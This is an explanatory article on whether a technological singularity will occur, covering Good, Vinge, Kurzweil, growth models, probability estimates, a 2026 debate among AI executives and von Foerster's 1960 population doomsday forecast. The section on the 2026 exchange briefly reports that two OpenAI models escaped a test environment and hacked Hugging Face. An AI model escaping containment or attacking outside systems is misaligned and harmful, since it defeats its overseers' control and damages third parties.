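# Will there be a technological singularity? Belief, scepticism and the view that it depends on AI or on contact from outside

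## What does the singularity thesis say?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology advances so fast that human affairs can no longer continue as before and people can no longer predict them. The idea dates from the 1950s. Most people who expect a singularity think that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it, usually within this century. Sceptics doubt that it will happen, that it is near, or that the idea is clear enough to argue about. Others think that ordinary progress will not produce a singularity but that a particular event might, such as the arrival of AI that works without human direction or an encounter with extraterrestrials.

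Part of the disagreement is about what "singularity" means. The main versions of the idea come from the mathematicians John von Neumann and I. J. Good, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and they do not all describe the same event.

### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computers and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. Together these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life in its familiar form could not go on.

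The whole statement is one sentence, in Ulam's paraphrase, and it does not mention machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves wildly, but Ulam did not explain how far he or von Neumann meant to take the comparison. Von Neumann's own 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can we survive technology*, suggests a similar concern. He worried that industry had always relied on spreading over more territory for its safety, and that the planet had become too small for this to continue.

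### Good's machine, and some terms

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records that in 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than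 not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Later writers distinguish several ideas that Good did not separate. *Human-level AI* is a machine that can do any intellectual task about as well as a capable human. *Superintelligence* is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, which is close to Good's ultraintelligence. *Autonomous AI* chooses and carries out long chains of work, including research, without human direction. Human-level ability does not guarantee autonomy, since a system might match a capable human at every task it is given and still never decide what to work on next.

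*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which is then better at building the next. The process can slow down. If a system starts with an ability of 100, the first round adds 50 points, and each later round adds half as much as the one before, its ability rises to 150, 175 and 187.5, and never passes 200. An *intelligence explosion* happens when the process speeds up with each round and quickly leads to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI and one of the idea's main advocates, compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky (2007) writes on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog that an explosion requires each improvement to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

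### Vinge's break

Vinge gave the event its name. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), an online question session, he recalled first using the term at an AI meeting in 1982 and then in the magazine *Omni* in 1983. He made his best-known statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He forecast that "within thirty years" people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. He defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules."

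He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought that minds able to run such experiments much faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from animals. He considered speed only the weaker form of superhumanity, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. The stronger form would differ in kind from human intelligence.

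Vinge quoted von Neumann's remark and noted that it concerned normal progress. For him superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He thought this intelligence could come from AI, computer networks, human-computer interfaces or biology. He was more careful about dates than the famous phrase suggests, adding that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023 with no such intelligence in existence, but the 2030 limit has not yet passed.

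### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, treats the singularity as a period rather than an instant, during which technological change will be so fast and its effects so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He argues that humans will come through it by merging with their machines. By the end of this century, he expects the nonbiological part of human intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence, and he regards the result as still human. Vinge had allowed for a merger as one route among several, but Kurzweil makes it central.

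Kurzweil dates the singularity to about 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument, traces the date to an extrapolation of computer hardware and a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society on a large scale. The book gives an earlier date, 2029, for AI that can pass the Turing test by conversing in writing so well that a judge takes it for a person. In the 2002 chat, Yudkowsky asked how the two dates fit together if superintelligent machines would already be at work by the earlier one. Kurzweil answered that passing the test would not cause a break in history at once, because the machines would need time to multiply, improve and combine with nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). In the same session, Vinge thought the second and third generations of superhuman minds might follow within weeks. People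 who expect a singularity can therefore differ by more than a decade on what happens after human-level AI.

### Three claims and who makes them

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) offers the most useful way to sort these versions. Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who had co-edited a large volume of essays for and against the idea, found three claims in every careful account of a singularity expected by the middle of this century. *Acceleration* means that some quantity, such as intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output, grows faster and faster. *Discontinuity* means a turning point in human history that people living before it cannot see past. *Superintelligence* means minds so far beyond ours that ordinary measures such as IQ become meaningless.

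| | Acceleration | Discontinuity | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reported him | Yes, in technology generally | Yes | No |
| Good | Yes, once an ultraintelligent machine exists | Implied: humans fall far behind | Yes, in machines |
| Vinge | Yes | Yes: old models fail | Yes, and it is the essence |
| Kurzweil | Yes, and it is the main claim | Only for people without enhancement | Yes, through merger with machines |

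Von Neumann's definition, in the first row, does not fit Eden's rule, although Eden calls it canonical. An earlier version of Eden's scheme left out superintelligence because he took it to be implied. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, uses that earlier version, in which the accelerating growth of some quantity leads to a discontinuity in human history. The choice of definition matters for anyone who thinks that something other than AI could cause a singularity. Under the earlier version, a singularity could happen without any superhuman mind, which would be a contradiction under Vinge's definition.

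Someone can also accept acceleration and superintelligence but deny the discontinuity. The physicist Eric Chaisson does, according to Eden, because he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier ones on a cosmic scale.

Yudkowsky sorts the field into three schools, which he calls accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good and himself). He argues that their modest claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone might make a prediction for 2099 by projecting today's rate of improvement in computers past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Vinge's strong claim implies that nobody can make such a prediction, while Good's implies that the projected rate is far too slow.

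The word has lost some of its standing because people use it so loosely. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, describes its use as inconsistent. It also notes that the word has fallen out of common use among researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### Three ways to grow

"Acceleration" hides a further ambiguity, because at least three different curves can accelerate.

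In *exponential growth*, a quantity doubles at regular intervals, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten, a sceptic, gives the examples of a bank balance growing at 1% a year, which doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing at 3%, which doubles in about 23. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles every 18 months, implies 33 doublings in fifty years, a gain of roughly ten-billion-fold. Kurzweil's illustration is a lake on which the lily pads double every few days. The owner sees no danger when they cover less than 1% of the water, but seven more doublings multiply them by 128 and fill the lake. However fast the growth, the quantity is finite on any given date.

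*Hyperbolic growth* has a doubling time that shrinks so quickly that the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. An argument that Yudkowsky made in 1996, which Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes, shows how this could come about. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AI takes over the research once it reaches human level. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

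2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After *n* doublings, 4/2ⁿ years remain. A quantity that starts at 1 therefore follows the formula *x* = 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is the time in years, and at *t* = 4 this divides by zero. The percentage growth rate doubles whenever the quantity doubles, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant. The formula depends on the assumption that each doubling needs the same amount of research.

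Growth reaches infinity by a finite date only if its doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on (2 years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), their sum grows without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. The "double exponential" growth that Kurzweil often finds in the history of technology, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, also stays finite at every date.

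An *S-curve* looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In the table, all three curves start at 1 and take about two years to double for the first time, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 100.

| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4 | no finite value | 3.9 |
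| 10 | 32 | – | 24 |
| 20 | 1,024 | – | 91 |

The exponential and the S-curve are indistinguishable in slightly noisy data for the first four years, but by year 20 they differ by a factor of eleven. The forecaster Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that natural growth always follows S-curves. He grants in *There will be no singularity extended* (2011) that a new S-curve can begin as an old one levels off, though with slow periods in between.

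The phrase "ever accelerating" in von Neumann's remark could equally describe an exponential curve, a hyperbola or the lower half of an S-curve. Kurzweil takes it to mean that progress is exponential.

### Why few believers claim a literal infinity

Felten objects that a true mathematical singularity needs growth faster than any exponential, and that he knows of no theoretical basis for expecting it. Most believers would agree. Hutter, an AI researcher who does define a singularity strictly, as infinite change in finite time, thinks the laws of physics will probably prevent one. He adds that computers are so far from the physical limits that reaching them would still transform the world, and that people could reasonably call the result an approximate singularity.

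Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that growth rates would remain finite but become so extreme that they would appear to rupture human history, at least to people without enhancement. When the writer Kevin Kelly criticised his use of exponential curves, Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that he was comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that outside observers cannot see past and at which nothing is infinite.

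Kurzweil conceded to Kelly that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, so the curve alone cannot single out 2045 or any other year. The date has to come from the consequences of the growth. In his example, only a few thousand scientists cared when the internet grew from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000, but the later doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed far more. A believer who dates the singularity this way has to say which level of technology transforms human life and why, and people can dispute the answer even when they agree on all the data.

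If a singularity need not involve anything infinite, the question is one of degree. In a comment under Felten's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the world economy could reach growth of 10% a year, or 100%, before it runs into the limits of technology and resources. He suggested that most people would call a large enough rise in growth a singularity.

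## What positions do people take on it?

If a singularity is a matter of degree, people can disagree about how much change would count as one, as well as whether that change is coming. Believers differ mostly over timing. A few think the singularity has begun, others, like Kurzweil, expect it within a few decades, and others say only that it will come eventually.

Some sceptics think a singularity is impossible, either because growth always levels off or because no machine could have real intelligence. Others think it is possible but too far off to matter to anyone alive today. Still others say the idea is too vague to be true or false, though they may still expect AI to change the world a great deal.

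People who hold the conditional view expect a singularity only if a particular event occurs, usually the arrival of autonomous AI. The event could also be an outside shock such as disruptive contact, meaning an encounter with an extraterrestrial signal, object, machine or being that abruptly changes human technology or society.

The conditional view is compatible with predicting a singularity or predicting none. Someone who thinks that only autonomous AI could cause a singularity makes the same prediction as a believer if she expects such AI to arrive soon and cause one, and the same prediction as a sceptic if she expects it never to arrive. She differs from both in the kind of news that should change her mind.

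### Strong and weak camps

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) sort the debate by how confident people are about the distant future. They ask whether AI that matches or surpasses people across many tasks will transform society, leaving aside whether the effect would be good. "Transformationalists" think such AI will, while "skeptics" doubt it, and each camp has a strong and a weak form.

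| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalist | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil) | The transformation is likely, if certain conditions hold (Bostrom) |
| Skeptic | Nobody can usefully predict technology that far ahead (Boden, Acemoglu) | Long-range prediction is possible, but believers use the wrong model (Modis) |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, said a "posthuman" future requires that present trends in technology continue and that superintelligence be technically feasible. He thought both conditions likely but not certain. The philosopher Margaret Boden doubts the value of all such long-range thinking, and the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years.

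A "strong" sceptic is not necessarily more certain than a "weak" one that a singularity will never come. Modis says that it cannot happen, yet he counts as a weak sceptic because, like the believers, he is willing to fit curves to long stretches of history. He therefore runs some of the same risk of error. Fisher and Severini point to his 2005 forecast that internet use would level off at around 72%, when use in the United States is now about 92%. Modis had presented the figure as notional, but the case shows how hard it is to predict the ceiling of an S-curve from its lower half.

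Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovations will come faster than the bottlenecks that slow them down. If bottlenecks grow faster, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress stays roughly steady. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier, and the result is a singularity. They think the answers to these questions can't be proved scientifically, and that transformationalists carry the heavier burden because they need a favourable answer to all three.

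This seems too pessimistic about the third question. The same paper cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which is evidence on that question and favours the sceptics. Anyone who follows Good instead of Kurzweil also has less to prove. Good's argument depends on a machine that can design better machines, not on earlier exponential growth in technology, so a century of slow progress would not refute it.

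The scheme also has no place for someone who expects a singularity from something other than AI.

### "If AI" and "only if AI"

"If AI arrives, a singularity will follow" means that AI is *sufficient* for a singularity, so there is no possible future with AI and without a singularity. "A singularity will come only if AI arrives" means that AI is *necessary* for one, so there is no possible future with a singularity and without AI. People often confuse the two claims, but neither implies the other. Heavy rain is sufficient to wet a street but not necessary, since a burst pipe would also do it. Oxygen is necessary for an ordinary fire but not sufficient, since ordinary rooms contain oxygen without being on fire.

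Combining the two claims gives four positions.

| | AI is necessary | AI is not necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is sufficient** | AI will bring a singularity if it arrives, and nothing else could | AI would bring one, but so might something else |
| **AI is not sufficient** | Nothing else could bring one, but AI might arrive and fall short | AI might arrive without one, and one might come without AI |

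Vinge belongs in the top right, because he counted biology as well as AI among the possible routes.

The bottom right could include some unexpected people. The philosopher John Searle argued against the possibility of non-biological intelligence. Someone who agrees with him must reject a machine-led intelligence explosion but could still expect one among enhanced human brains. Fisher and Severini note that Bostrom makes a similar point. He expects biology to impose limits that machines would escape, however, since transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons.

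An older example is the American historian Henry Adams, who predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He took the rate at which coal output doubled and extended the pattern to human thought. His forecast did not involve AI, and it failed.

How strong a claim about AI and the singularity is depends on the kind of AI it refers to. "Human-level AI is sufficient" is a stronger claim than "superintelligence is sufficient", because a less capable machine would have to be enough. For claims about what is necessary, the order reverses. "Only superintelligence could bring a singularity" is stronger than "only human-level AI or better could", because it rules out more futures.

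Different events would refute the claim that human-level AI is sufficient for a singularity and the claim that it is necessary. If human-level AI arrived and the next fifty years looked much like the last fifty, few people would still think it sufficient, but it might still be necessary. A singularity brought about by gene-edited scientists or an alien library would refute the second claim but not the first. A long halt in AI research would refute neither, though it should lower the expectations of anyone who thinks AI is the only route to a singularity.

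### Nielsen's chain of probabilities

Few people hold either claim with complete certainty, so it helps to put the positions in terms of probability. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen did this for the AI route. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, broke Vinge's story into three events:

- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
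- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence until it far exceeds ours.
- C: the world changes so much that it becomes unrecognisable. This is the singularity.

The expression p(B|A) stands for the probability of B in those futures where A happens. Nielsen's equation is

p(C) = p(A) × p(B|A) × p(C|B)

Multiplying the first two factors gives the chance that A and B both happen. Nielsen assumes that B cannot happen without A, so this is the chance of B. Multiplying by p(C|B) gives the chance that B and C both happen, which is the chance of C because he also assumes that C cannot happen without B.

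He asked what range of values a reasonable person could defend for each factor, given how little anyone understood about brains or machine intelligence. People are routinely overconfident even about simple things. In a 1960 experiment he cites, subjects who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He thought that putting the chance of human-level AI at 1% would require an insight into human thought that nobody yet had, while putting it at 99% would mean dismissing every unknown obstacle, as well as a chance of at least a few per cent that civilisation suffers a major setback first.

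| | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI within 100 years | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Rapid self-improvement, given human-level AI | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Unrecognisable world, given rapid self-improvement | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.2% to 73% | 1.2% to 51% |

Nielsen was most struck by the bottom of the range. Even a sceptic who takes the lowest defensible number at every step ends up with a probability of one in 500, which is high for an event that would end the human era. He concluded that anyone who dismisses the idea outright should give a careful argument for why it will not happen.

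The result depends partly on how he divided the path. With six steps, each with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the range would have run from one in a million to 53%. A sceptic can therefore reduce the lower end of the range by naming more obstacles, and a believer can raise it by combining them. The ranges are also judgements from 2011. Progress in AI since then has made the low values for A harder to defend, but it is less directly relevant to B and barely relevant to C.

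### Adding the other routes

Nielsen's equation treats AI as necessary. A person who disagrees needs a second term, for futures in which human-level AI never arrives. If S stands for a singularity from any cause,

p(S) = p(A) × p(S|A) + p(not A) × p(S|not A)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives human-level AI a 60% chance of arriving this century, and a singularity a 30% chance if it does. The chance of a singularity through AI is then 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. In the 40% of cases where that AI doesn't arrive, she gives disruptive contact a 1% chance, and a singularity a 10% chance if such contact happens. That adds 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.04%, for a total of 18.04%.

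Other routes add to the second term in the same way. If she also gives a 5% chance to a programme of intelligence amplification (raising human intelligence by drugs, genes, implants or tools), and a 20% chance that such a programme would lead to a singularity, this adds 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.4%. She would have to subtract a tiny amount to avoid double-counting futures in which both routes succeed. The 30% in the first term has to cover every cause of a singularity in futures where AI arrives, including contact.

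In this formula, if AI is sufficient for a singularity, p(S|A) is 100%, and if AI is necessary, p(S|not A) is zero. The person in the example accepts neither claim, although she comes very close to thinking AI necessary. A sceptic who finds the idea of a singularity too vague would not assign any of these probabilities, because she doesn't think S describes a definite event.

By this formula, contact should matter most to sceptics about AI. With these numbers, raising the chance of contact from 1% to 100% would add only four percentage points to the total. But if a sceptic gives human-level AI a 2% chance, keeps the other figures and leaves out amplification, AI contributes 0.6% and contact about 0.1%, so contact accounts for a seventh of the total. If she thinks human-level AI is impossible, contact accounts for all of it.

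### The exchange of 2026

ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity". Four days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Executives and critics argued for weeks about whether Altman was right. Eden's three claims (acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence) help to show what each of them meant.

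Altman gave his fullest account of his view a year earlier in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he claimed that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He asserts acceleration but rejects a sudden break. He wrote that the singularity happens "bit by bit", along "one smooth curve", and that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He repeated on the podcast that AI had followed an exponential curve with no single defining moment, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*.

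Altman observes that the curve of technological progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He therefore has the same problem as Kurzweil, because the curve alone cannot make the present special. His best candidate for what does make it special is AI that speeds up AI research. In 2025 he called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" but granted that it was not the same as AI rewriting its own code without people.

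Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival AI company, wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity." He was replying to a post about recent advances that mentioned the Hugging Face attack, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He had said something similar in January. Musk asserts that the singularity has arrived without committing himself to any of Eden's claims, so there is little to test.

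Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had been more cautious in May, when he closed Google's annual developer conference by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* reports that in an interview a few hours later he explained that he took the word to mean "the era that we're in". By that definition the singularity has already begun, although most listeners probably thought he meant it was still some way off.

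*Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis*, an account in the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta of another talk at the conference, reports that Hassabis expects full artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) within a very few years and thinks nobody can predict with confidence what will follow. He expects very fast improvement in small steps rather than the sudden arrival of a superintelligence. He therefore accepts the unpredictability in Eden's discontinuity but plays down the turning point.

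Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. He is plainly sceptical, but his remarks do not show which of the three claims he rejects. None of them is about consciousness, and a machine could far exceed human abilities without being conscious.

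Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, gave the most detailed reply in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complains that none of the executives has defined the term, and then tries several definitions. He does not think that technology has accelerated beyond human control, because people can still switch it off. A person at OpenAI launched the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and Marcus argues that a physical firewall or the usual safeguards would have prevented the attack. He also argues that people have not merged with computers and that the future has not become impossible to foresee. To judge whether current systems amount to Good's ultraintelligent machine, he lists ten feats from an earlier bet about AI matching the best humans, and counts at most two that they can manage.

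Marcus also points to companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired people. This is weaker evidence than the ten feats, because it shows that AI could not yet do certain jobs at an acceptable cost but reveals little about whether AI research is speeding up. He thinks superintelligence may come someday, though most likely not this decade, and doubts that anyone will look back on a single moment as the singularity.

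Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were working on a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jackson's objection is in effect a version of the conditional view, because it makes a singularity depend on autonomous AI.

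Bostrom thought people might never know exactly when they had entered the singularity. According to The Week, he told Business Insider that someone falling into a black hole notices nothing different when they pass the event horizon, even though they can never return. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current AI but thought it still lacked the ability to keep learning. He compared working with it to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

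If Bostrom is right, ordinary daily life in 2026 is not evidence against Altman's 2025 claim that humanity is "past the event horizon". But Bostrom's comparison also makes it hard for Altman to know that the claim is true. Both sides need measurements, because nobody could settle the question by how the present feels.

| | Has it begun? | Acceleration | Discontinuity | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
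| Altman | Yes | Asserts it | Denies a sudden break | Close |
| Musk | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hassabis | "Foothills" | Asserts it | Unpredictable aftermath, but no single day of arrival | Expects a gradual approach |
| Huang | Dismisses the talk | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Marcus | No | Denies that it is beyond human control | Doubts a single moment | Possible, but probably not this decade |
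| Bostrom | Perhaps impossible to tell | Sees the first signs of self-improvement | Implies one that people might not notice | Sees an important ability still missing |

All six were talking about AI, and none of them said in these statements whether anything else could cause a singularity. The exchange is therefore relevant to whether AI would be enough to cause one, but it leaves open whether AI is necessary.

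Altman and Marcus also disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both reject the idea of a single dramatic moment and think superintelligence is possible. They disagree partly about whether a gradual process should be called a singularity, which no evidence could settle. Their factual disagreement is about dates. In 2025 Altman predicted that AI would exceed human intelligence in all areas by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*, while Marcus thinks this decade is too soon.

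## Does the long record of growth point to a singularity, whatever drives it?

The executives who argued about the singularity in 2026 were all talking about AI, but an older argument for it does not depend on any particular cause. Human progress has sped up for thousands of years, even as its main driver changed from farming to trade to industry. If the pattern holds, progress will keep speeding up whether or not anyone can name the next driver. On this view, AI is one more driver in a long series, and if it fell short, something else would take its place.

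Population is the clearest test of this kind of reasoning, because a 1960 forecast had it reaching infinity on an exact date that has now passed.

### Infinity on 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in the journal *Science* with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They began with ordinary biology. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth and their numbers follow an S-curve. People, they suggested, are different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger human population forms a stronger coalition against nature, so its growth rate should rise with its size. They wrote this as

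dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

where N is the number of people, t is the year, and a and k are constants to estimate from the data. If k is extremely large, the equation describes exponential growth. For any smaller positive k, the population reaches infinity on a definite date.

They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that k was 0.99. When k is 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate. Their formula for the population in year t was

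N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%, which is small for two thousand years of rough estimates. The final date was uncertain by five and a half years either way. With these constants, each doubling of the population takes about half the time left before that date.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth rate by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
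| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |
| 1 July 2026 | over 470 billion | 8.3 billion | about 265% |

The figure of 8.3 billion comes from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections and puts actual growth this year at 0.83%.

The forecast did well for about three decades. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms notes that in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, the real population was still above the forecast, and he gives this as a reason to take the model seriously. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says the population began to fall short of the forecast in about 1993, and adds that the equation had been more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. This should worry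 anyone who extrapolates a long trend, because von Foerster's equation closely fit two millennia of data and then predicted population well for three decades, but within another thirty years it was wrong by a factor of more than fifty.

His paper also offered an argument for trusting the date. Charlemagne, with the population figures of his day, could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But the estimates converge only because the pattern held throughout that period, which does not show that it will continue. The formula also fails when extended into the past, where it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. He and his co-authors explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning in the distant past, but it could also stop holding in the future.

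Von Foerster may not have meant the date seriously. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out that it was his 115th birthday, and cites a report in *Time* from soon after the paper's publication that he did not really expect an infinite population. The paper's subtitle made the forecast depend on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. He wanted a control mechanism, which he called a "peoplo-stat", to cut births to about half their rate at the time. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, although no such mechanism exists. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* describes the conference that researchers held in a Vienna palace to mark the day.

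### More people, more ideas, more food

The old trend needs an explanation even though it ended, since two thousand years of faster-than-exponential growth is unlikely to be a coincidence. The usual explanation is a loop in which people have ideas, some ideas produce more food, and more food keeps more people alive to have further ideas.

Von Foerster's equation follows from two assumptions. The first is that food limits the population, so a 1% improvement in technology soon leads to 1% more people. The second is that everyone has the same small chance of finding an improvement, and that others copy it. Twice as many people will then improve technology twice as fast, so the population's percentage growth rate will also double.

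For example, take a million people whose ideas raise the food supply by 0.01% a year. If the population grows with the food supply, it takes about 7,000 years to double. Two million people then raise the food supply by 0.02% a year, so the next doubling takes 3,500 years, and the one after that takes 1,750. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 14,000 years. Growth accelerates because more people produce more ideas and those ideas feed more people, even if nobody becomes cleverer and no single invention matters much.

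The loop broke when more food stopped leading to more people. As societies grew richer, parents had fewer children, and extra output raised living standards instead of population. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the forecaster Theodore Modis attributes this to higher living standards giving people things to do that they preferred to having children.

Von Foerster published his model around the time population growth began to slow. The mathematician and biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that growth reached its highest rate ever in the early 1960s, though nobody knew it then, according to the Slovenian report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Austrian press agency APA that the model agrees remarkably well with the data from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. The economist Javier Birchenall also accepts the mathematics,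 but thinks von Foerster mistook a passing demographic change for a universal law, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung.

Demographers now expect population growth to end rather than accelerate. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight decline. It puts the probability of a peak within this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier, and attributes the change to rapid falls in fertility in populous countries.

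In the simple model, a constant population improves technology at a constant percentage rate, so technology still grows exponentially, but its growth rate stops rising. A smaller population than expected therefore does not by itself mean slower technology. *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (Alexander, 2019) argues that history was on course for a singularity until population growth slowed. In the audio version (SSC Podcast, 2019), Alexander credits Paul Christiano with most of the essay's good ideas.

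Societies can postpone the effect by moving a larger share of their people into research, but that share can't exceed 100%. On Alexander's account, the long acceleration was real, but its cause has stopped working, so anyone who extends the old curve today needs to identify a new cause.

### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil intends his "law of accelerating returns" to hold through this kind of break. His statement of it in a reply printed with *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* is narrower than the name suggests. He claims that the basic measures of information technology, such as calculations per second per dollar after inflation, grow exponentially across a series of "paradigms".

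A paradigm is a way of solving a problem, and progress within each one follows an S-curve. Engineers in the 1950s improved computers by shrinking vacuum tubes until they couldn't shrink them any further. Transistors took over, followed by integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected three-dimensional chips to come next. He argues that each paradigm provides more powerful tools for developing the next, so a chain of S-curves can add up to continuing exponential growth.

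He claims similar gains in software. The optimisation expert Martin Grötschel found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

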